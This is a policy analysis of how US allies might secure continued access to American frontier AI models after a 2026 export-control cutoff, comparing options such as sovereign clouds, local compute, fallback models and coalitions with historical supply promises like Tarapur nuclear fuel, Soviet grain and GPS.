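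A lawsuit would probably not keep the service on. Microsoft would normally have to obey the order while it sued, and American courts have little power to review export controls. The Swiss copy of the code could do more. The Stack reports that Microsoft would give its partners the legal rights they need to use the code. Microsoft was already making such arrangements for Bleu and Delos, which run data centres in France and Germany, but had yet to make them for its public cloud. A partner that took over would need engineers who understood the code, and it would get no more updates. It might also face American penalties if the order covered the code itself.

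Smith's pledge concerns orders to suspend cloud operations, but Washington can act more narrowly, and a provider that fears penalties may give way before there is any order to contest. US sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, named only him but put the whole court's email access at risk. Chavez recounts that Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. Microsoft later corrected that statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut him off or lose service entirely.

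Amazon runs its European Sovereign Cloud separately from its other regions, with staff who live in the EU and will eventually all be EU citizens. Google sells its most cautious customers an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. According to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), Microsoft released AI tools in October 2026 that work offline on a customer's own hardware. It also began letting European partners oversee its engineers' access to customers' systems.

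Of these products, the disconnected ones offer the best protection, because the provider cannot switch them off remotely. An order could still stop updates, repairs and support. A disconnected system also needs its own copy of the model's weights, and developers seldom release the weights of their best models.

Chavez concludes that providers' measures can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, but cannot stop it. A delay can be enough if the order is short-lived. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so users of a service that kept working for three weeks after the order would not have lost access.

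### Computing power and model weights on allied soil

An American developer that still controls its model can block German accounts even if the model runs in a data centre in Frankfurt. The data centre does give Germany somewhere to run a different model, or its own copy of the same one.

Most allies have little such capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of the world's high-performance AI computing power at around 75% in 2025 and the EU's at less than 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

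An ally that held both the weights of a frontier model and the chips to run it would have the strongest protection available, because it could keep using the model even if the developer were ordered to cut it off. Without new versions, its copy would become outdated, but the government would have months to find a replacement.

The same independence makes a stolen copy dangerous. If someone misuses a hosted model, the developer can close the account or add a filter, as Anthropic did for every user of Fable 5 in June, but neither measure would stop a thief who has the weights. Each extra site also gives thieves another target. As an invented example, suppose ten allies each held a copy and each had a 2% chance a year of losing it. The chance that at least one copy leaked within a year would be about 18%, so a developer might trust every ally individually and still refuse to supply them all.

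Encryption can reduce the risk of theft, but whether the ally can still be cut off then depends on who holds the key. A developer could place encrypted weights in an allied data centre, on hardware that unlocks them only with a key the developer renews each week. A stolen file would be useless without the key, but Washington could order the developer to stop renewing it. If the ally held the key, that order would have no effect, but a thief who broke into the ally's systems might get both the file and the key.

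The most realistic arrangement is therefore probably a few heavily guarded sites for defence and other essential government work. Leicht recommends something similar, with contracts that let developers' models run there. These sites would not protect the thousands of companies and hospitals that use ordinary hosted services.

### A weaker model in reserve

Those users could fall back on a less capable model from a developer in a friendly country, such as France's Mistral. To switch quickly, they would need software that works with more than one model and would have to test the replacement in advance.

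Leicht suggested a joint European fallback of this kind in early 2026, but in June he was much more doubtful about relying on a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. In *The Moonshot*, he argues that if Washington locks down the best models, a follower can no longer study or copy them and will drop further behind. If Washington doesn't, a country would do better to import them.

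Leicht's argument against followers is strong if the goal is to keep up with the United States, but weaker if the goal is to have an emergency reserve. A hospital that loses its American model needs something that can sort referrals and draft letters next week, even if it makes more mistakes. Leicht accepts that followers are useful where frontier capability does not matter.

Cyber defence is the hardest case, since attackers may have better tools. *Europe 2031*, a scenario published in 2026 by Daan Juijn, Judith Dada and five co-authors, imagines a wave of ransomware that does the most damage to organisations that had switched to weaker European systems. The episode is fictional, but it illustrates a real drawback of using the reserve every day instead of keeping it for emergencies. Governments may be tempted to use it every day, because a developer with few users will struggle to survive.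 Leicht warns against forcing companies and public bodies to buy an inferior product for this reason.

Publishing the reserve model's weights would let every ally keep a copy, but the US government might object. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that produces a podcast on AI, Leicht said that an open model four months behind the frontier would give terrorists and hostile states each dangerous new capability four months after it first appeared. It would also undercut the American companies that pay for frontier research by selling exclusive models.

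### Compute for access

Leicht's preferred way for an ally to get frontier models is to help American developers build data centres quickly on its territory. The developers are short of computing power for inference, which means running finished models for customers. In return, they would guarantee the ally's companies the same models that American companies can buy, at the same time.

He would make these deals with developers rather than with Washington, because agreements with Washington tend to spread into other subjects. His example is the technology deal between Britain and the United States, which ran into trouble in December 2025 when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. A developer with a large data centre in Britain would also have a reason to lobby for Britain. If officials planned to restrict a model, the developer could ask them to exempt the countries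 whose computing power it needed.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that this would matter much in a security crisis. He cited a report in *Wired* that Anthropic had helped provoke the June order by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials alleged had ties to China. Leicht replied that equal commercial access protects against a different danger, that Washington will let Americans use a model but keep it from everyone else. He said that no market had Fable 5 in June, so nobody had less access than the Americans.

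That was true of the outcome, but the order itself covered only foreigners. A developer that could check nationality would have left Americans connected, and a guarantee of equal access would then have conflicted with the order, which would have prevailed. Leicht's point about lobbying is stronger, because officials might have written a narrower order if several companies with data centres in Britain had lobbied them.

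He thinks hosting data centres would help less with the most sensitive models, which go only to vetted users. The ally's companies and agencies would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on ties to China.

Nobody has yet signed a deal of this kind, and many allies may build too slowly to get one. Leicht thinks an attractive offer would be about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre typically takes 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Speed matters because a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over the centre's life, more than the owner would lose if electricity prices doubled.

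Critics also object to the concessions involved. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, complains that advocates would have Europe offer almost anything for frontier models, including energy and permitting incentives for the largest American cloud companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would limit the cost by offering faster permits and grid connections instead of energy subsidies or tax cuts. But residents may still resent a data centre that is connected to the grid before a new housing estate.

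Forethought proposes that allies also buy large stakes in AI companies, once these go public, in exchange for guaranteed access. This has the same limitation as a data-centre deal, because it gives the ally influence over a company, but the government has the power to order a cutoff.

### Chipmaking machines, memory and other inputs

Allies also control things the American government needs. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65% of the world market. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, and South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. RAND Europe (2025) advised the EU to aim for "strategic indispensability" so that it could negotiate continued access to computing power and frontier models.

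ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced machines, so it ought to be the best case for this approach. To test it, Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024, when Washington wanted the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They could have applied American law to ASML's machines from the start, an option one of them called a "pistol on the table", but they waited, mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

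This is partly because ASML depends on the United States too. It makes its most advanced machines under an American licence, and their light source comes from its subsidiary in San Diego. Stopping deliveries would ruin ASML's business, and Washington could respond by putting pressure on Dutch finance or security.

Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage only if the other side cannot replace what the country supplies, would lose more from a stoppage than the country would, and cannot break the stoppage by retaliating elsewhere. ASML clearly meets only the first condition. This is one case, under a president who liked working with allies, and the Dutch never threatened to stop supplying anyone. Still, it is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that goodwill protected the Dutch more than ASML did.

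A cutoff of AI models takes effect within hours, while a retaliatory embargo on lithography machines would reduce the supply of new chips only after months, because chip factories could keep using the machines they have. The first companies to suffer would include chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which are potential partners of the Dutch.

### A coalition of suppliers

Allies might do better as a group than alone. The blogger guywj reports in *The Future's Not Set* that, after the June shutdown, Judith Dada outlined such a coalition in *The Economist*. Each member would contribute what it has, and they would bargain together for access to frontier models. *Europe 2031*, which Dada co-wrote, makes a similar recommendation.

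A coalition's main weakness is that the United States could offer each member a private deal. When Leicht sketched an allied project to build a frontier model, he considered who would stay loyal. His judgements apply fairly well to a bargaining coalition because its members would face similar American offers and threats.

| Country | What Dada would have it contribute | Leicht's view of its likely role in a joint project |
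|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Founding member, through the EU |
| Germany | Industrial data | Founding member, through the EU |
| Canada | Energy | Founding member |
| Norway | Energy | Cooperation from outside |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Unlikely to join reliably for now |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment | Unlikely to join reliably for now |
| Britain | Talent and security expertise | Unlikely to join reliably for now |

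If he is right, a coalition formed now would lack Korean memory and Japanese equipment, two of its three strongest contributions. If South Korea defected, the Americans would still not have Dutch machines, so the remaining members could withhold those. But American retaliation would fall on fewer countries. It could include tariffs, or less intelligence sharing and support over Ukraine, which many European governments value more than access to any model.

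The blogger guywj concedes that Washington might get members to abandon the coalition one by one, but argues that building a joint model would carry the same risk and cost far more. Governments could reasonably try bargaining first and reuse the coalition if they later decided to build. The members would still need a way to hold each other to the plan, such as a fund to compensate whichever country the United States punished first.

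### Turning to China

Forethought argues that none of this will influence the United States unless allies have an alternative. China is the only other country with comparable AI, so Forethought says allies should be willing to turn to it if the United States denies them the access they need for their security. In practice, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would currently consider.

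The threat would also undermine the bargain it was meant to protect, since Washington wants help in keeping advanced technology from China. An ally that kept open the option of supplying China would give American officials a good reason not to trust it with their best models. Many allies also rely on the United States for their defence, so Washington might not believe they would carry out the threat.

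A more believable alternative is for an ally to keep copies of Chinese open-weight models as an emergency reserve. This breaks no export condition, but it gives the ally little bargaining power.

Forethought's most extreme idea is for allies to acquire the means to destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access after developing superintelligence. Washington might never believe the threat, because attacking a nuclear-armed country would be so dangerous for the ally.

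### Europe's ownership rules

The EU is considering a more conventional kind of independence. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, would set four assurance levels. The lowest would require infrastructure located in the EU, and the highest would require control of the full supply chain, free of interference by countries outside the EU.

The lowest level would offer almost no protection against a cutoff, since the provider could still be American. Higher levels require European ownership, which would prevent Washington from simply ordering the provider to drop a customer but would not end the provider's reliance on American chips and models. Only the highest level addresses that reliance, and it may be impossible to reach with advanced AI while American companies design the best chips.

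Chavez calls ownership rules an incomplete answer that could take years and cost billions of euros. He acknowledges that Europe wants them because they are one of the few tools it can use without American cooperation. An ICLE issue brief argues that a strict rule on who may supply computing power would hurt European users more than the foreign companies it excluded. Advanced chips and memory are scarce, and large AI companies have already reserved much of the available capacity for years ahead.

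Those costs would be lower if governments used the top level only for a few essential systems. A tax office could run its core records on a European service and use an American model to help staff write letters, so losing the American model would only be an inconvenience.

### The $500 billion alternative

Full independence would require allies to build their own frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years.

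| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies or parts of them | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power and taking over public supercomputers at the start | $25 billion |
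| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write code in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht says he is no expert on chips and expects only the order of magnitude to be right. For comparison, Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone. A group of rich countries could afford the project, but governments would have to provide most of the money before they knew whether it would work. Leicht would make members pay in early and bar them from withdrawing the money, so that Washington could not easily buy them off.

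*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the Oxford Martin School, is more optimistic. It argues that if European and other allied countries pooled their computing power, they would probably have enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up. Uppsala University (2026) suggests starting with a small group of countries and expanding later. Leicht thinks starting small would fail because the group would lack both the money and the political weight to resist American pressure.

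Even his version would at first depend on the United States for chips, and probably for coding agents until it had its own. He would protect the chip supply by threatening to withhold lithography machines and other inputs, hoping Nvidia would lobby Washington to let it keep selling. He calls this a highly risky bet, and Dylan's interviews give further reason to doubt it. Allies also could not use the same leverage to bargain for American models.

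In early 2026, Leicht argued against allies building their own models. He wrote that other countries could not match the United States and China, and he considered a complete cutoff a remote danger. The June order changed his view of how far allies could rely on Washington. He now thinks that if frontier models prove decisive and the United States stays this unpredictable, allies would be secure only with a model of their own.

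Leicht has not recommended that these countries build their own models. Reed's written introduction to the interview says he thinks they should, but in the interview Leicht says he is "not sold" on doing so now. He expects that governments will never pay for it, and he would rather try compute-for-access deals first. Forethought advises allies against building their own models because it thinks they would struggle to catch up.

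Leicht says he would change his mind if governments became willing to pay and the United States blocked access deals or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries. However, he estimated in June that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

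## How have similar promises fared in other fields?

Governments have promised each other steady supplies of uranium, grain, oil, defence equipment and satellite signals, and several of these promises later faced a crisis. The United States made the promise with the strongest terms, a 30-year guarantee of nuclear fuel for India, but stopped honouring it after about 17 years. A pledge on satellite navigation has held since 2000, although its terms were among the loosest.

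### Tarapur: fuel in exchange for inspections

In the early 1960s India invited bids for a nuclear power station at Tarapur. It had planned to use reactors that run on natural uranium, but an American company asked to offer ones that need enriched uranium, and two American companies then submitted the lowest bids. India chose the American design and so came to depend on a fuel that few countries could make.

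To cover that risk, the United States promised in the 1963 agreement, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *International Agreements for Cooperation*, to sell India all the enriched uranium Tarapur needed for 30 years, up to a fixed total. In return, India would use no other fuel there, use the station only for peaceful purposes and admit inspectors. It could extract plutonium from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing, only if both governments agreed that inspections would still work.

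India objected in principle to inspections of imported equipment. According to the agreement, it accepted them at the Tarapur nuclear power station because the station would run only on American fuel. India also agreed to stock no more fuel than one full load plus whatever both governments thought necessary to keep the station running smoothly. It therefore needed American consent to build up a reserve against a cutoff.

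In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from the Tarapur power station. Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. After a grace period, a country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state could get American fuel only if it opened all its peaceful nuclear facilities to international inspection. India had built some facilities itself and refused to open them.

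In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, declined to approve two fuel shipments to Tarapur, India. President Carter overruled it the next month. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), Carter warned that if the United States withheld the fuel, India could say that Washington had broken their 1963 agreement and that India was free to reprocess the fuel it already had. His deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told the U.S. Senate (1980) that India had kept its side of the agreement.

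Congress could block the shipments only if both houses voted against them. The House voted against them 298 to 98, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to let them go ahead, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Even so, the supply soon ended. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament in April 1981 that only one of the two shipments had arrived. According to his statement, in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), American officials had offered no hope of more and had suggested ending the agreement amicably. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* counts both shipments as exported, but Rao said again in 1982 that the second never came.

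Rao argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. American officials replied that they had to obey the law. The agreement's wording gave the officials little support, because it made exports of equipment subject to American licensing law but put no such condition on its promise to sell fuel.

Some Americans thought India was the one breaking the agreement. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that India had repudiated its obligations by claiming that it could use the plutonium for any purpose after 1993. No court decided who was right, and Rao told parliament that India did not want to go to one.

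India could still bargain with the spent fuel at Tarapur. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the U.S. Senate that this fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. India said it could do as it liked with the plutonium if fuel shipments stopped. Rowen called the plutonium "a kind of hostage" and thought India's position came close to blackmail. Christopher cited the same danger as a reason to keep supplying fuel.

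In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead and that the rest of the 1963 agreement stay in force. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the talks stalled for a time because France wanted inspections to continue after 1993. France eventually supplied Tarapur until 1995, when it too began to require inspection of all facilities. China then took over the supply, followed by Russia.

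Tarapur kept running, partly because reactors use fuel slowly. In October 1982, two years after the Senate vote, a member of India's upper house said the station was working at 40 to 50% of capacity and quoted the prime minister as expecting the fuel to last until 1984.

The United States had a serious reason for its decision. Senator Abraham Ribicoff argued that if India got an exemption, other countries would ask for one, and the new law would lose its force. Congress took the danger of nuclear proliferation far more seriously after 1974, which made the 1963 promise hard to keep. An AI promise lasting decades could also become hard to keep if models became much more dangerous than expected.

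### The 2008 assurances and what they bind

Indian negotiators tried to avoid another fuel cutoff like the one at Tarapur when they made a new nuclear agreement with the United States. The text, published in the U.S. State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), says the United States will support India in building up a fuel reserve to protect its reactors against supply interruptions for as long as they run. If supplies still fail, the two governments will bring together friendly suppliers such as Russia, France and Britain to restore them.

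India agreed to put its civilian nuclear facilities under permanent international inspection. It had also promised to keep its military programme separate and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests.

In 2007, the Indian government told its left-wing allies that the fuel assurances in the US-India nuclear agreement would become American law once the US Congress approved it. But in his *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* (2008), President Bush described the assurances as "political commitments" that the agreement did not make legally binding.

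Indian officials rejected this reading, according to *U.S. delivers 123 blow to India* (Varadarajan, 2008). They pointed out that India's own duty to accept inspections was binding, and that no other American nuclear agreement contained such fuel assurances. But DNA's *US offers no perfect answers on N-deal* reported that William Burns, a senior American official, told senators the government could not force American companies to sell.

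In the law approving the agreement, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, Congress adopted the Bush administration's account of what the agreement means. Under the law, any fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean much less than a lifetime's supply. The law also makes it US policy to try to stop other countries from supplying India if American law ends US exports.

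That policy seems to contradict the promise to bring together other suppliers. The State Department reconciled the two by saying the promise covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, so it would not apply after another Indian nuclear test. When he signed the law, Bush said it did not change the fuel assurances. But Varadarajan (2008) noted that by referring to Bush's earlier statements, Congress had given them a legal status that would outlast his presidency.

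The agreement's procedures are better than its promise. A government that wants to end the agreement must give a year's notice, state its reasons, and then hold consultations. If it demands its nuclear material back, it must pay the market value and the other side's costs, and consider the need to keep reactors running. But it can stop supplying as soon as it decides the consultations have failed, and it owes nothing for refusing to send more fuel. If the two sides disagree, the agreement provides only for negotiation.

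India must also keep allowing inspections after the agreement ends, for as long as the material covered remains in the country. An ally negotiating over AI could instead ask that its own export conditions lapse if the supplier cuts it off.

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and no reactor supplied under the 2008 agreement is running, so the assurances remain untested. Meanwhile, India has bought uranium from several countries, which probably protects it more than the disputed text does.

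### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, offers a backup source of uranium that does not depend on any one supplier. Its board decided in December 2010 to set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium. Donors including the United States, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates contributed $150 million, enough to run it for an estimated 20 years, according to NucNet.

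Kazakhstan hosts the bank, but the IAEA owns the uranium. The bank reached its full stock of 90 tonnes in December 2019, which is usually enough to fill one large reactor from empty or to refuel it three times.

A country may buy from the IAEA's fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. It must also be complying with an agreement for inspection of all its nuclear material, according to the IAEA. India does not have such an agreement, so its Tarapur plant could not have used the bank.

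No country is known to have drawn on the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of low-enriched uranium. That may mean the uranium market works well, since the bank is meant only as a last resort. Russia holds a similar reserve at Angarsk, and the United States also has one.

A comparable reserve for AI might be a copy of a capable model, held by a neutral body with enough chips to run it for a group of countries. But stored uranium remains usable for decades, while a stored model would need regular replacement to stay very useful. The developer would have to keep supplying new weights, which the United States could forbid.

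### Grain for the Soviet Union

In 1980 the United States kept a promise about grain sales that it had made to its main adversary, the Soviet Union. It had made the promise for its own benefit. Soviet buyers had quietly bought huge amounts of American grain in 1972, which helped push up food prices, so the two governments signed an agreement in October 1975 to make Soviet purchases more predictable.

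The Soviet Union agreed to buy at least 6 million tonnes of wheat and corn a year for five years, starting in October 1976. It could buy another 2 million tonnes a year without asking. The United States promised not to use its discretionary export powers to stop those purchases, but it could reduce the amount if its total grain supply fell below 225 million tonnes, a figure both sides could check.

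After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter wanted to punish Moscow. He had earlier allowed it to buy 25 million tonnes of American grain that year. On 4 January 1980 he blocked 17 million tonnes but let through the 8 million that the United States had guaranteed.

The agreement therefore survived one of the worst crises of the late Cold War. But Carter could keep the promise and still impose a severe embargo, because the promise covered less than a third of the 25 million tonnes the Soviet Union wanted. If it had covered the full amount, he would have had a much stronger reason to break it.

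American farmers disliked even the partial embargo, and the Soviet Union replaced much of the missing grain by buying from Argentina and other countries. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the embargo and lifted it in April 1981. In 1983 the two governments signed a new agreement that raised the guaranteed minimum to 9 million tonnes.

Japan, a close ally of the United States without such a promise, had fared worse in some ways. It got most of its soybeans from the United States and had done nothing to provoke a cutoff. In June 1973 President Nixon stopped soybean exports to hold down prices at home, and within days replaced the ban with licences that let exporters fill only half of each existing order. Japan later helped pay to expand soybean farming in Brazil, which became a major competitor to American farmers.

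### Contracts that export controls could not touch

American export controls hurt allies again in 1982. Reagan wanted to delay a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe, so he banned European companies from delivering equipment that they made under American licences or as subsidiaries of American companies. Many had already signed contracts. The British, French, Italian and West German governments objected, and several ordered or encouraged their companies to deliver anyway. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

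American exporters complained that foreign customers would stop trusting them. Congress had responded to the grain embargo with a January 1983 law protecting existing farm contracts. In July 1985 it added a broader rule to the Export Administration Act, so that new foreign-policy controls could no longer block exports under licences already issued or under contracts signed before the President told Congress of his plans.

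The President could still override contracts if he certified to Congress that a breach of the peace posed "a serious and direct threat" to America's strategic interests. He also had to certify that blocking the contracts would help remove the threat, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat did.

The rule did not apply to controls imposed for national security or to the emergency sanctions law, which Reagan used to ban most trade with Libya in January 1986, six months after he signed the amendments. Congress repealed the rule along with most of the old act in 2018. The act's replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, contains no general protection for existing contracts.

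The farm rule, which is still in force, bars the President from blocking agricultural exports under an existing contract if delivery is due within 270 days, except during a war declared by Congress or a national emergency that he has declared. A law passed in 2000 goes further by generally requiring a vote of Congress before the President imposes a new unilateral sanction on food, medicine or medical devices. The sanction then expires within two years unless Congress renews it. But that law does not protect products on the export control list.

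The 1985 rule would have done little for foreign subscribers to Fable 5, because Lutnick cited national security in his June 2026 order. A similar rule would protect hospitals that use AI only if Congress applied it to national-security controls and to products that the Commerce Department adds to its list later. The certification that Congress required in 1985 would be a reasonable model for an exception to such a rule.

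### Canada's oil and gas

In North American energy trade, the United States was the buyer and wanted a promise of supply. During the 1970s, Canada taxed its oil exports and cut sales to the United States. The two countries' free-trade agreement, which took effect in 1989, limited Canada's power to do this again. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) kept the rule when it took effect in 1994, though Mexico refused to accept it.

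Under Article 605 of NAFTA, Canada could still restrict energy exports in a shortage, but it could not reduce the share of its supply available to American buyers below the average of the previous three years. In a hypothetical case, if Canada usually sold 60 of its 100 barrels to the United States and its supply fell to 80, any restriction would have to leave 48 for American buyers, so both countries would share the shortage.

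Another article narrowed the usual security exception. The two countries could restrict energy trade on security grounds only for reasons such as supplying the military, responding to an armed conflict they were involved in, or preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States has therefore accepted a much tighter security clause with an ally than the one in its 2020 trade agreement.

In return, the United States accepted similar limits on its own power to restrict imports of Canadian energy, which gave Canada a more secure market. Canadian critics said the rule would force their country to export fuel in an emergency. But Canada never imposed a restriction that would have triggered the rule, so the rule was never tested.

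The 2020 agreement dropped the rule after American oil production had risen greatly. Canada kept selling most of its oil to the United States anyway. When President Trump threatened heavy tariffs in early 2025, some Canadian politicians wanted to restrict energy exports, but Alberta, which produces most of Canada's oil, refused to support this. Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sold to three American states in March 2025 and suspended it a day later under threat of higher tariffs. Alberta's producers and fear of retaliation seem to have protected American buyers at least as well as the old treaty rule.

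### Priority for allied defence orders

Security-of-supply arrangements deal with shortages of defence equipment. The Pentagon has them with well over a dozen countries, including Britain, Japan, Australia and, since August 2024, India.

The Pentagon's security of supply arrangements with partner governments rely on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the US government give an order a priority rating. An American company must fill a rated order before unrated ones. A partner government can ask the Pentagon to get a rating for something it urgently needs. In return, it usually asks its own defence companies to sign a voluntary code of conduct under which they put urgent American orders first.

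The arrangements are not legally binding, and a high place in the queue does not remove the need for an export licence. The Pentagon can also change the order of deliveries. In June 2024 the White House said that air-defence missiles due to go to other foreign customers would go to Ukraine first.

The same act can hurt allies. In April 2020, during the mask shortage, the manufacturer 3M said the Trump administration had asked it to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. Within days, 3M and the administration reached a deal that let the exports continue. Canada has closer ties to the American priority system than any other country, but that system was built for defence.

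For AI, this approach would help more with a shortage of computing power than with a ban. If data centres were full, an allied cyber-defence agency could ask the US government to put its work ahead of that of ordinary customers. Such priority would not have helped in June 2026, when the order barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 regardless of how much computing power was free.

### The GPS signal

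The Global Positioning System (GPS) is the closest technical parallel to hosted AI. The US military operates the satellites, and foreign users depend on a signal that it can change at any time. From 1990 the military deliberately made the civil signal less accurate through a feature called Selective Availability, which could make a civilian receiver wrong by about 100 metres.

In 1994 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it intended to provide the civilian GPS signal worldwide without charge, and would give at least six years' notice before ending it. In May 2000 President Clinton switched off Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of that signal, which made civilian receivers roughly ten times more accurate. In 2007 the government said that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. The first was launched in December 2018.

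Foreign users paid nothing for GPS and accepted no conditions. The United States gained a worldwide market for its receivers and hoped GPS would remain the standard as Europe planned a rival system, Galileo.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 soon tested Clinton's decision. Six days later, the American body that managed GPS said it had no intention of ever using Selective Availability again. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq did not change this.

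When the United States stopped deliberately degrading civilian GPS signals in 2000, the military gave up a tool it no longer needed much. President Clinton said that the military could deny the signal in a particular region if national security required it. Degrading the signal everywhere would also have harmed American pilots, drivers and emergency services. Chavez regards GPS as a real but limited precedent, because allies today fear losing cloud and AI services.

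Europe built Galileo anyway, for many billions of euros, and opened it to the public in 2016. The promise had held for sixteen years by then, but European governments still did not want to depend on a system run by a foreign military.

### Why some promises held

| Promise | Who in the supplier country would lose from a breach | What the supplier could still do while keeping its word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
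| Fuel for Tarapur | Few people | Very little, since it had promised all the fuel | Failed |
| Soviet grain | Farmers and grain traders | Refuse anything above 8 million tonnes | Held |
| Canadian energy | Oil and gas producers | Cut exports in proportion to supply | Untested |
| Civil GPS signal | Most of the country, which used the same signal | Deny the signal in one region | Held |

A promise's legal form explains little about whether Washington kept it. India had a detailed agreement that both governments ratified under their own procedures, while the GPS pledge began as a statement of policy. Washington kept its promises when it had another way to respond to a crisis and when breaking them would have hurt many Americans. On Tarapur, Carter mainly cited relations with India and the spread of nuclear weapons, and those arguments won fewer votes in Congress than a threat to farm incomes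 might have.

Four cases are too few to prove a rule. The promises also differed in how much they required of the supplier, and the United States may have found it easier to sell wheat than uranium to a country that had just tested a nuclear bomb. But the cases fit the theory that a promise lasts when the supplier would lose a lot by breaking it.

An AI promise could copy the grain agreement by covering only a defined minimum, such as the models already used in hospitals and power grids. The United States could then withhold newer models in a dispute without disrupting essential services. American AI companies would lose sales from a cutoff, much as farmers did in 1980, but there are fewer of them and voters are less likely to sympathise with them.

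### Where hosted AI is different

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is how quickly a cutoff takes effect. India's Tarapur nuclear plant ran for years on the fuel it had, and the Soviet Union could draw on its grain stores while it looked for new sellers. A hosted model stops within hours, and the ally has no stock to use while diplomats negotiate. The promise therefore has to prevent the interruption or give enough notice to switch. Consultation after the cutoff eventually produced a French supplier for India, but it would come too late for a hospital that relies on the model.

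An ally also has no equivalent of India's spent fuel. When an American company closes an account, it leaves behind no valuable material that the United States would want to control, so the ally has to find its bargaining power elsewhere.

AI products also keep changing. A tonne of wheat in 1980 was as good as a tonne in 1976, so the two governments could agree on a quantity that would mean the same thing five years later, but a guarantee of Fable 5 would be worth less every year. The promise could instead follow the Canadian energy rule and give allies a fixed share of the supplier's current capacity.

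Foreign GPS users had some protection that foreign AI users lack. Satellites broadcast to everyone and cannot single out receivers by nationality, so the old method of degrading the signal hurt French and American users alike. Anthropic's foreign customers had similar protection by accident in June 2026, when Americans lost access too. If AI companies get better at checking who their users are, the US government will be able to cut off foreigners with less harm to its own citizens.

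Engineers removed the switch from the newer satellites, but they can't easily do the same with a hosted model, because its provider needs to be able to close accounts to collect payment and stop misuse.

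## Why might a supplier refuse to promise, or an ally decline the offer?

Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, travelled to Washington in June 2026 to sign the Pax Silica declaration. His first request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal assurance, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). American officials have some good reasons to refuse such requests, and an ally might also have good reasons to decline the promise if Washington offered it.

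### Flaws that need action within hours

If a flaw lets any subscriber use a model to break into networks, attackers gain from every hour officials spend on procedure. Under rules like Chavez's, officials would have to pick a permitted ground, notify allies and consider milder steps before cutting off access. A cautious official might also wait for legal advice. The next dangerous flaw may not fit any of the grounds negotiators thought of.

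The administration has defended the June order in similar terms. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says officials thought Amazon's findings were enough proof of a security risk. It quotes a description of export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

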